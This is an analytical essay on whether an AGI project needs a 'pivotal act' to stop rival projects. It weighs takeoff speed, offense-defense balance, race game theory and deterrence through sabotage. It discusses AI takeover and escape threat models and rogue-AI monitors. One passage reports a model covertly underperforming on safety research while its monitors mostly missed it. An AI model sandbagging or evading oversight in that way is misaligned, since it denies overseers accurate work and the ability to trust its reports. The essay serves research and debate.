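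All of this depends on the character of the people in charge. Bensinger shared Porter's pessimism about any group that would be inclined to give in to temptation, and his answer works only if a group without that inclination runs the project. This helps explain why Yudkowsky asks for moral humility as well as good intentions. Leaders who sincerely wanted to help humanity, but were sure they already knew how, might use the AGI to impose their ideas and never allow the stable period.

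A project could become a single veto point without performing a pivotal act. If every rival gave up, the last project would have the same power over everyone else and the same need for leaders who wouldn't abuse it.

### What comes from the difficulty of alignment

The standard for alignment mindset doesn't depend on a pivotal act. Suppose only one laboratory could ever build AGI, and nobody could steal its work. It would have no rivals to stop and would need neither secrecy nor a lead. But it could still kill everyone by building an AGI it couldn't control, so it would need the alignment mindset as much as any other project.

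Coral gives Amber much the same advice about software unrelated to AGI. A company that wants to build a secure operating system needs about three experienced security experts working full time with high authority, and one of them should be a cofounder. Hiring an adviser isn't enough, because an adviser has to win an argument before every change. A chief executive without the security mindset may also hire somebody who only sounds convincing.

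A commenter on Yudkowsky's document, lc, had a similar doubt about intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency does well at tasks such as finding a flaw in a particular router, where even a nontechnical manager can tell whether the work succeeded. lc barely knew how to use a common machine learning tool, but expected to be able to pass off floundering as groundbreaking AI research to the agency's leaders "all damn day".

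Coral also explains why small improvements may not help much. If the odds against a project are a million to one, good advice might improve the odds fivefold, but they would still be 200,000 to one against. If the odds against it were five to one, the same improvement would raise its chance of success from about 17% to 50%. This may be partly why Yudkowsky draws such a sharp line between adequate and inadequate projects. He thinks most projects are so far below the line that a bit more caution would make almost no difference.

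Trustworthy command is needed partly because alignment is difficult and partly because of the pivotal act. Even if there were only one laboratory in the world, its board would need to understand the danger. But a board that suddenly publishes the work is a threat only because other people could then build or run the AGI, and leaders who would misuse the AGI become much more dangerous once nobody is left to oppose them.

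The argument for a pivotal act also depends on alignment being difficult. If it were easy, the project wouldn't need to hold an AGI for a year before trusting it. Its rivals could align their own AGIs too, so there would be much less reason to stop them.

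## Whether a pivotal act is needed

Yudkowsky's derivation assumes that only a powerful AI will stop other projects from destroying the world. If a milder measure would work, no project would need to hold a dangerous AGI for a year while learning to trust it with a pivotal act.

### Why a weak AI would not be enough

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If all the large companies held back, smaller ones would gain the same ability later. He concludes that a careful project can't prevent disaster by building something harmless, because that wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

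People would prefer a "pivotal weak act", in which an AI too weak to be dangerous does something that keeps every other AGI from coming into existence, and that people couldn't do without AI. Yudkowsky argues that no such act exists. The other projects don't want to stop, and the people who run them are about as capable as those who would like to stop them. If ordinary human ability were enough, someone could stop them today. Nobody can, so the careful project needs a system that finds methods its developers couldn't have found, and weakness won't make such a system safe. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design actively keeps it from melting down.

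Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate plan is to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. Public debate might improve, but Facebook would keep working on AGI. Even if the leading project somehow stopped Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. Suppose five projects follow the leader, and each has a 20% chance of building an AGI that kills everyone. Humanity has about a 33% chance of surviving all five. Stopping one of them raises that only to 41%, while stopping four raises it to 80%. The 20% is invented, and Yudkowsky's own figure would be much higher, which would make stopping a single project almost worthless.

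He also doubts that developers could teach an AI the necessary skill through safe practice. They can let it fail a million times at an inexpensive, harmless task, but they couldn't let it fail a thousand times at burning every GPU, because other people would notice. They also can't give it only the skills they want. An AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and an AI able to stop every rival could also do many things its developers don't want it to be able to do.

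In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc thought Yudkowsky's point that an AI able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones was wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular fields, and the skills they train improve much faster than the others. Habryka, another LessWrong user, replied that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that companies can push only slightly ahead in one field without improving the model everywhere. Neither gave figures for how much of the gain carries over. Habryka's reply is closer to what Yudkowsky meant, because Yudkowsky was writing about an AI good enough to stop all its rivals, and a program that can only play chess is no evidence about such an AI.

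A bigger gap in the argument is that even if people can't stop the other projects today, it doesn't follow that only a dangerously clever system could help. An AI can add a great deal of work without being cleverer than people. lc says current models are much better than lc at security research because they can read all of an application's source code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight, yet they do almost nothing that lc wouldn't understand if they explained it. An AI can also supply evidence that didn't exist before. Once there is a dangerous AI, people can show it to legislators, which doesn't require outwitting anybody. Neither point proves that a weak AI could keep every other project from building AGI, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't prove that it couldn't.

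### Christiano's alternative

Christiano answered Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from people, that this could happen as an abrupt coup, and that the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. But he called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AIs could shorten the period of danger by advancing alignment research, by showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

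Free energy here means opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet. Examples in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, include profitable businesses nobody has started and computer chips nobody has hacked, secured or bid up in price. If aligned AIs already run those businesses and guard those chips, an AI that escapes from its developers will find less to take.

None of these contributions has to end the danger by itself. Suppose the danger lasts ten years and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe each year. Humanity has a 35% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If better research cuts the ten years to seven, the chance rises to 48%. If demonstrations also lead to rules that cut the yearly risk to 7%, it rises to 60%, and if aligned AIs use up enough free energy to cut the risk further to 5%, it reaches 70%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how three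 modest improvements could double humanity's chances. Yudkowsky expects the yearly risk to climb toward certainty as more projects learn to build AGI, and in that case the calculation fails.

A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* suspected that many such measures cancel each other out. For example, if aligned AIs quietly block every attempted escape, legislators may never see anything that frightens them.

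Christiano hopes for aligned AIs that write software, run factories, manage militaries and enforce the law about as well as unaligned AIs could. Most of humanity, using aligned AIs, could then hold its own against a smaller group that used unaligned AIs freely. This requires alignment in almost every kind of work, whereas Yudkowsky's plan for a minimal AGI requires it in one extremely difficult task. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky prefers a narrow task because he is very skeptical that anybody can align AIs without making them less competitive.

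Bensinger objected that even if people could align AGIs exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die, because attackers have the advantage. Christiano replied that one could say the same about terrorists, who also "just happen" not to have found a way to kill everyone. He expects people to respond to new weapons by building defenses, then restricting access by law and treaty, and eventually perhaps forming a strong world government. He thinks such a government is more likely to come from gradual politics or conflict between states than from a laboratory taking over the world. He would leave most of these problems to a later society in which AIs do decades' worth of thinking in a short time.

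Another reader of that exchange noticed that a pivotal act would be hard to carry out in a world full of nearly equal AIs. If slightly weaker AIs have already taken the available opportunities, a careful project with a new AGI can't easily overpower its rivals either. The pivotal act Yudkowsky has in mind might therefore be impossible, as well as unnecessary, in the world Christiano describes.

Kosoy proposes the term "AI defense system" against unaligned AI instead of "pivotal act". The term leaves open what the system would look like, whether many institutions would run it, and whether it would stop rivals from building AGI or only protect people from what they build. But the system would still need a very capable aligned AI, so alignment would be no less important. Kosoy also thinks a pivotal act makes more sense if progress is sudden, because one project would then have a transformative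 AI while nobody else was close, and that AI's actions would settle the future.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch warns that a team planning to use force on its rivals will be hard to manage and prone to rash decisions. A pivotal act could still be necessary despite these harms. Christiano does question whether one is needed. He thinks it takes extreme confidence about what governments will do to prefer a laboratory's overwhelming power to ordinary influence on policy.

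Someone can reject the pivotal act and still think the danger is large. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He and Yudkowsky now disagree much more about what would help than about whether people should be frightened.

### How suddenly abilities could jump

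If AI improves gradually, people can use each generation to defend against the next. But if one project goes from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence in a few weeks, aligned AIs won't have had time to use up any of the opportunities that a misaligned superintelligence could exploit.

Byrnes makes a detailed case for the sudden version in *Foom & Doom 1*. He doesn't expect large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to become AGI. He expects researchers to discover a different kind of AI that learns more as the brain does. Once this new kind of AI looks at all relevant to AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence might take zero to thirty person-years of research, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions. Training might need only a single gaming GPU. The whole jump would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run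 passed both points.

Byrnes describes the end point of AI development as something like a million fast, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He compares the free energy this would create to a pile of gunpowder the size of Mount Everest, and he can't see it burning away gently. Even if middling AGIs spread around the world for five years first, he thinks the superintelligence that followed could still outbid or crush them. He also thinks adding more stages wouldn't help unless there were implausibly many, because at least one step would still be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

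Secrecy is a problem for Christiano's plan in this scenario. If word got out about how the new AI worked, other people would soon build it, leaving no time for anything else. If the developers kept it secret, outsiders couldn't assess the risk, join in the alignment research or prepare society for it. Byrnes concludes that the plausible ways of using AI to stay safe are to carry out a pivotal act or to let very powerful AIs with good motives do what they think best. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he tentatively adds that pivotal acts, "bad as they are", may be less bad than any other plan.

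The speed of AI progress can jump without a visible break in what AI can do. Christiano has used a model in which the speed of progress grows with the square of the current level, so the level follows a hyperbola and goes to infinity at a definite date. Kosoy suggests that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI specially suited to improving itself. The second starts lower and then overtakes the first. To use invented numbers, suppose the first curve is 1/(10 − *t*) and the second is 1/(5(6 − *t*)), where *t* is in years. They meet after five years, at a level of 0.2. Progress is smooth until then, and the level doesn't jump when they meet, but it starts rising five times as fast, and the time left before it goes to infinity falls from five years to one.

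Events since 2022 look more like what Christiano expected. He predicted that early powerful AIs would learn from smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. lc thinks this describes the AIs of 2026 well and that the sharp gain in ability Yudkowsky warned about hasn't happened, even though companies already use AI heavily in AI research.

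Some commenters thought lc made too much of this. One thought Christiano's predictions were only somewhat better than Yudkowsky's, and reported that Christiano now gives slow takeoff a 40% chance. Christiano calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. If the secondhand 40% figure is right, the best-known defender of gradual progress now thinks a faster takeoff is more likely than not.

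Another commenter pointed out that danger can appear suddenly even when ability grows steadily. Successive models may seem harmless because each is still below the level at which it could deceive its developers and escape, until a slightly better model crosses that level. Four years of gradual progress are therefore better evidence about ability than about danger.

Byrnes can answer that progress in LLMs tells us little about an AI nobody has invented yet. But later events have weakened part of his case. In 2025 he expected LLMs to remain an ordinary research aid, like a search engine, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. This makes it less likely that progress will stall until somebody finds a new kind of AI, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump once they do. In *Foom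 & Doom 2*, Byrnes also allows that LLMs might invent the more dangerous kind.

Whether any project could act alone depends partly on how far ahead of the others it is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. Epoch also gave the models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, though neither met the standard on any task. Companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the comparison doesn't show exactly who is ahead. But nothing in it suggests a lead of even one year, the lower of the two figures Yudkowsky gives.

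The gap between the United States and China looks larger than the gap between American companies. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than the two countries' total capacity, and a lead in computing capacity doesn't translate directly into a lead in time. If AGI needs enormous data centers, American companies together may have a useful lead over China while having almost none over each other. If Byrnes is right about the gaming GPU, data center size will hardly matter.

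### Whether attack beats defense

Byrnes argued in 2022 that even if progress is gradual, one unaligned AGI might be able to kill everyone despite the best efforts of aligned ones. He doubted that an equally or more capable aligned AGI could protect people from an AGI determined to kill them, except by aggressive steps such as preventing that AGI from existing.

Many of Byrnes's examples concern what people would let a defending AI do. It might need full access to the computers of the power grid and the military to fix all their weaknesses, and the owners might take years to trust it that far. An attacker wouldn't wait for permission, and could bribe or trick somebody at a radar station in Siberia into reporting a nuclear attack. In a pandemic, an aligned AI could design a vaccine quickly, but Byrnes noted that scientists apparently designed a working COVID-19 vaccine in a day, and this helped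 less than one would hope because so much had to happen afterwards.

The researcher Carl Shulman suggested in reply that an aligned AGI could use its head start to improve itself, send self-copying machines into space, and build enough industry and military hardware to block any later attack, all without entering another country's territory. Byrnes thought that a company careful enough to align an AGI would probably refuse when the AGI asked to make itself vastly more powerful, and would go back to publishing cancer research. Another reader replied that a project willing to do everything necessary to align an AGI would also understand why it had to use the AGI.

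Shulman's suggestion is close to a pivotal act, since one project would become too strong for anyone to attack. But that project wouldn't have to stop its rivals from building AGI, or even threaten them. If the suggestion would work, the need for something decisive doesn't imply the need for a unilateral pivotal act.

Byrnes also argued that engineered viruses wouldn't have to kill everyone by themselves, because an AGI could combine them with captured military drones and long blackouts. Another participant replied that there were still too few reliable ways to kill everyone. A second or third virus does less damage than the first, because survivors stay at home and take precautions, and armies would probably protect food and water. Byrnes was unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage with several kinds of weapon. He said he felt much more strongly that people needed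 to find out whether a pivotal act was necessary than that it definitely was.

His essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* continued the argument, claiming among other things that AGIs could wipe out humanity and learn to run the world without people after very little preparation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, however, Byrnes concedes that the essay assumed in various places that alignment is hard, or that aligning an AI makes it much less capable. Someone who expects aligned AIs to be plentiful and as capable as misaligned ones can therefore accept much of his reasoning about weapons and still expect the defenders to succeed.

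The number of possible attackers also matters. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and groups will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. If there were 10,000 of them, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching an attack that got past the defenses and killed everyone, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving. This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the attacks as independent. Defenses that stop one attack will often stop similar ones, and people can improve the defenses after each attempt. Still, defenses that are good enough against five laboratories could be far too weak against 10,000 possible attackers.

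Solving alignment wouldn't remove the problem if some of those people wanted to do harm. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which several groups have AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves, and vicious people order theirs to attack first while better people hope for peace. It concludes that the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads, even if the attempt is risky. This is a prediction about what frightened people would do, but it also gives a reason for a pivotal act even if AI is aligned.

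Defenders may get some practice, however. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, a misaligned AI that expects its developers to replace it might try to take over while its chances are still poor. It might also overestimate its strength, or want something less than control of the world. A failed early attack would show people which defenses needed work and would be the kind of demonstration Christiano hopes for. Such a failed attack is much less likely if AI goes from harmless to superintelligent in a week.

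In one recent case, people used a strong model for defense before anyone had exploited the weakness it found. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026).

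Almost everything favored the defenders here. Nobody was using HAWK yet, its designers could withdraw it, and the people who found the attack wanted to report it. If HAWK had already been protecting bank accounts, the same 60 hours of work could have helped a criminal. The case suggests that giving defenders the best models first can work well for software that somebody can fix or withdraw quickly. It is much weaker evidence about viruses or radar stations, which were Byrnes's main worry.

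### Whether AI can help with alignment in time

Christiano expects AIs to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time AIs can double the speed of AI research, they can probably also speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky instead pictures people solving alignment with almost no help from AI, in the year before the pivotal act.

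Faster alignment research isn't enough if capabilities research speeds up just as much. Suppose dangerous AI is five years of human research away and a solution to alignment is eight. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the danger arrives after six months and the solution after almost ten. The solution arrives in time only if alignment research speeds up at least 1.6 times as much as capabilities research. Christiano acknowledges that AI shortens the timetable for both. Kosoy suspects that alignment will gain less, because success in capabilities research is easier to specify and training data for it is easier to produce.

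Recent results fit Kosoy's suspicion fairly well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026) describes AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is much more than Byrnes expected of LLMs, and is progress on the kind of work Christiano had in mind. But the agents could measure whether each method worked, and nobody yet knows how to measure whether a superintelligence is aligned.

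Models do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one safety proposal from each of 92 pairs and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random choices would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little judgment. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

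Christiano argued that checking research is far easier than producing it in almost every field. The two results don't contradict him, because the models in *TASTE* judged proposals, whereas checking usually means looking at finished work. But a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers would have to choose which of their ideas to pursue, and it couldn't yet leave that choice to the models. Human experts would become the bottleneck, and even they seem to disagree about nearly a quarter of such choices.

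A more basic problem, which Byrnes raises in *Foom & Doom 1*, is that an unaligned AI doesn't care about solving alignment. At best it wants to impress the people who judge its work, and people have often found wrong ideas about alignment impressive. At worst it tries to deceive its judges. Byrnes also expects that any AI of the new kind that could do useful alignment research would find it easier to invent superintelligence.

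OpenAI found something similar to the first problem in one of its own models. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. Its output did not disclose that the safety work was worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

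The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. So the model wasn't necessarily trying to stop people from solving alignment. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing, the gap had grown during training, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. A company that relied on such a model could lose more than a third of its expected progress on safety without knowing why.

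This counts against Christiano's alternative, but it doesn't make a pivotal act easier. The project would still have to align an AGI well enough to trust it with immense power, and do so before its competitors caught up. If AI can't be trusted to help with that work, people will have to do it themselves, and they might have only a few months because the leading developers are currently so close together. Byrnes, who leans toward a pivotal act, says in *Foom & Doom 2* that somebody would need a plan for solving alignment and would have to carry it out correctly, and he doesn't think anyone has such a plan.

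## Whether a project should intend a pivotal act

Planning a pivotal act could be a mistake for a laboratory even if such an act were humanity's only hope. The laboratory would have to hire people for the plan and maintain it for years, among competitors who might hear about it, before anyone knew whether the AGI would work. If the side effects of planning are bad enough, the plan could make a catastrophe more likely even though the act itself would have prevented one.

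### Critch's case against the intention

Critch wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in April 2022 because he had heard the same argument from dozens of people. The argument has three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it with great care. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. So the first group should use its AGI to make weapons, such as drones carrying small electromagnetic pulse charges, that destroy the other groups' hardware.

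Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say the *world* lets the other projects continue, not the group. The first two steps then show only that somebody has to stop the other projects, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Rather than stop them itself, a company could help outsiders regulate AI, for example by showing them what its systems can do before it has AGI.

The argument needs the further premise that nobody else will act in time. Some of the people Critch met supplied it, telling him in earnest that laboratories should use force "because otherwise it won't get done." Critch shows that the argument is incomplete without this premise, but a person who is sure that governments will fail can add it. About a year later, one reader conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research than the reader had expected, though there was still no ban.

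Critch also objects that merely intending a pivotal act has harmful effects. A project that plans to shut down its rivals has to hire people who will treat the rest of the world as adversaries, or at least tolerate that attitude. Critch expects them to distrust neighboring institutions, which will then stop cooperating. Inside the project, he expects the feeling of "us against the world" to get harder to maintain as people come and go, and a new employee who questions the plan may look like a future traitor. If the team gets a powerful technology, its members will want to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defense.

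In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive might worry that employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against their own employer. The kind of screening Yudkowsky wants usually keeps out people who would break the law for a cause, but this plan calls for such people.

Competitors will probably learn that a project intends a pivotal act when its staff change jobs. They then have more reason to race, because whoever wins will control the future and decide which theory of alignment to use. They may also fear being injured if an attack on their hardware goes wrong, and Critch thinks desperate people take more risks.

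He gives no examples of a project that suffered this way, so his predictions rest on general experience of how people behave. He was glad that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to believe in pivotal acts. Those companies have still competed fiercely, which suggests that intending a pivotal act would worsen an existing race rather than start one.

A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought a project's earlier intentions would hardly matter, because if its AGI is aligned, the developers can ask it what to do, and it will talk them out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. The commenter argued that rivals can foresee this, so they shouldn't race any harder against a project that favors pivotal acts. This argument doesn't fit the minimal AGI in Yudkowsky's plan, which would design molecular machines and avoid thinking about people, and so couldn't give good advice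 about how governments would react. Rivals would also have to trust that the AGI was aligned, and the distrust and haste that Critch describes could do harm before the AGI existed.

Critch wants humanity to have shutdown tools for emergencies such as an irresponsible country building AGI unsafely. He doesn't want AGI developers to build the tools, partly because an AGI that designed them might be deceiving its developers. If a public agency had the tools instead, it would need strict command and security, but the laboratory would no longer need a lead long enough to overpower everyone else.

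Bensinger's main complaint was that Critch was encouraging people to shun anyone who spoke well of pivotal acts. He argued that even if there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one, people should discuss the options now instead of rushing into a plan at the last minute. He also pointed out that harm can follow a policy that doesn't cause it. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act might do no damage itself, yet leave everyone to be killed by somebody else's AGI.

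This is a good defense of discussing pivotal acts, but a weaker defense of a laboratory that plans one, since researchers can discuss them without any laboratory having such a plan. Bensinger does think that careful projects will already be much slower than careless ones, and that any unnecessary delay could be fatal. He and Critch disagree about whether getting agreement from others is an unnecessary delay.

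### Whether it means taking over the world

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects to the amount of power a pivotal act would involve. A laboratory that could restrict powerful computers everywhere would have overwhelming force. Even if it wanted only that one policy, it could use the same force to dictate a new world order. Christiano thinks existing states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence.

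Mitchell Porter, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2017 document, described the aim more bluntly as an AI that can "take over the world without killing anyone", after which its owners would decide what to do with unlimited power.

Bensinger thought this description misleading, because he believed that everyone dies if nobody acts and that it hardly matters who does. He added that the people who perform a pivotal act needn't give their own values any more influence over the distant future than anyone else's, and that MIRI's plan was designed to prevent them from doing so. He also pointed out that Porter's own proposal, to go straight to extrapolated volition, would determine the world's future just as firmly, but with less time to choose the direction.

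Bensinger is probably right that the phrase suggests motives the project wouldn't have. But his reasons are about what the project would do with its power, while Christiano objects to its having that much power. If a foreign company announced that it would soon be able to defeat every army on Earth but promised to touch only data centers, few defense ministers would be reassured. Even completely sincere leaders can change their minds or lose control of the company. And if it matters so little who performs the act, the project has less reason to insist on acting alone, except that bringing anyone else in would take time.

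### Who would run the alternative

People who reject pivotal acts still have to say what should happen instead. Yudkowsky pressed this point in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, asking who would run and enforce the "AI immune system" that Critch wanted states and companies to build together. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who objected, and whether the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens.

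Other commenters asked whether the system could work. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, suspected that its electromagnetic pulse devices would amount to missiles, so a false alarm could mean firing one into another country. The commenter sketched a design in which many separate machines inspect internet traffic. They can send a central computer only alerts in a fixed format and a regular signal that shows they are still running. The central computer has no other outside connection, and people review every alert before anything fires. An attacker who took over one of the machines could send false alerts or hide real ones, but couldn't easily take over the central computer.

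No such design helps if the machines can't recognize a rogue AI, and the commenter doubted anyone could say what evidence of one would look like. Another participant thought every kind of detector had a serious flaw. An inaccurate detector either shuts down computers everywhere or misses rogue AIs. An accurate one that nobody updates has to recognize AIs that didn't exist when people designed it. If people keep it updated, an AI can attack the people who write the updates.

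Even a small error rate would matter. If the system monitored ten billion devices and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would raise 10,000 false alarms, or about 27 a day. Each time, somebody would have to decide whether to destroy another person's property, possibly abroad.

A single project that tried to keep the world free of AGI would have many of the same problems. It would have to find the GPUs, destroy them and stop people from making more, including in countries that objected. The difference is that nobody else would have a say in how it did this. Still, one commenter noted that the usual pivotal act at least has a clear result, which is that no rival has the hardware for AGI. The commenter didn't know of any process as concrete. Critch has a better answer than Yudkowsky to the question of who should act, but he hasn't shown that the people he would choose could do the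 job.

### When racing pays

In *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, the forum user yefreitor uses a simple game to examine how a pivotal act might affect a race. Two equally capable projects each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither races, both get 0. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both. Building the first friendly AI is worth *u*₁ to a project, and having the other project build it is worth *u*₂, which is less than *u*₁ but better than a catastrophe. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability *p*.

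Suppose first that the winner can immediately control all other AI development. The world then runs the risk *p* only once, even if both projects race. Each is equally likely to win, so each can expect

(1 − *p*)(*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − *p*.

A project that holds back while the other races can expect (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p*, which is less than it could expect from racing too, unless catastrophe is certain. Holding back doesn't make the world safer in this case, and it gives up the project's chance of winning. So a project that expects its rival to race should race too, however high the risk.

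If the winner can't stop the other project, the world runs the risk twice when both race, and survives with probability (1 − *p*)². A project can now remove one of the two risks by holding back. Racing against a rival that is already racing pays only if *p* is below

(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 2).

If *u*₁ is 1 and *u*₂ is 0, this limit is one third. In both versions of the game, racing against a rival that holds back stops being worthwhile once *p* is above *u*₁/(*u*₁ + 1), which is one half for the same values.

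| Risk *p* | If the winner can stop the other | If the winner can't stop the other |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both race; 20% chance of catastrophe | Both race; 36% chance |
| 40% | Both race; 40% chance | One races; 40% chance |
| 60% | Both race (60% chance) or neither does (none) | Neither races; no chance |

At a risk of 60%, a race is possible only if one project can stop the other. In that case, both projects would prefer that neither raced, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contrasts it with the prisoner's dilemma, whose only stable outcome is that both sides defect. In a stag hunt, credible assurances can be enough to prevent a race, but a project known to be planning a pivotal act would have trouble giving them.

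But the 20% row supports Yudkowsky. Both projects race in either case, and a winner that stops the other cuts the chance of catastrophe from 36% to 20%. The benefit grows with the number of projects that would otherwise run the same risk.

The result also depends on how much each side minds losing. If a project fears its rival so much that *u*₂ falls to −0.5, the limit rises from one third to 60%, so the project will race at much higher risks even if the winner can't stop anyone. If both sides believed Bensinger that it hardly matters who wins, *u*₂ might be 0.8, and the limit would fall to about 5%. But when the winner can stop the other side, a race remains stable however little the two sides care who wins.

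The game's *p* doesn't depend on how carefully a project works or how far ahead it is, so the game can't show the value of a long lead. The game also assumes that holding back is permanently safe if both projects do it. Yudkowsky would reject that assumption because he expects a third project to build AGI later.

### A more ambitious project needs more security

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* warns that an American project to build an AI powerful enough to give the country a decisive advantage would probably provoke a response from rival states, as nuclear weapons and the space race did. Besides holding back or racing to build the same thing, rivals could steal the American AI or wreck it.

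In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, perhaps first by covertly interfering with its training runs and, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They advise the United States against a crash program to build superintelligence because rivals would probably try to stop it rather than accept permanent weakness or a risk of extinction.

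A project that plans a pivotal act therefore needs better security than one that only wants to sell software. Suppose an ordinary AI company faces two serious attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, so that its yearly chance of losing its work or having to start again is about 2%. If governments learn that it plans to overpower everyone and they attack twenty times a year, that chance rises to about 18%. To get back to 2%, the company has to cut the success rate of each attack to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and they understate the risk, because frightened governments would probably send better attackers as well as more of them.

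Yudkowsky's "adequate" level of opsec protects only against silent, routine theft, so it wouldn't be enough against a government that believed the project threatened its existence. Such a government would make a special effort, and might not care who noticed. Guards and encryption don't protect a building from missiles. The project would need something like military-grade protection, from the kind of body that Yudkowsky doubts anyone could trust with command. A more frightening plan therefore makes it harder to meet the standards for both security and trustworthy command.

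The project's host government would be a danger too. It could send police to the building to seize the AGI, without having to steal it.

Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would be reliable. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, because counting chips and data centers can miss a breakthrough in algorithms. David Abecassis of MIRI worried in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states hadn't agreed on what would justify an attack, and that a threshold set too close to superintelligence would trigger an attack too late. There may also be no data center to attack if Byrnes is right that a single gaming GPU might be enough.

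The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. As *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains, mutual assured destruction assumes that each side can safely retaliate after an attack but can't safely strike first. After a rival's successful pivotal act, a state may have nothing left to retaliate with, so it has to attack earlier, when it can only guess what the rival is building. It may then attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone.

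Better information would reduce both mistakes, but outsiders would find it very hard to inspect a closed project with security strong enough to keep out states. A project that had given up on a pivotal act could show foreign inspectors its plans and safety tests while guarding its model weights. A project that planned to disable the inspectors' computers would have to hide its plans as well.

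## Reasons for a single project that do not rest on a pivotal act

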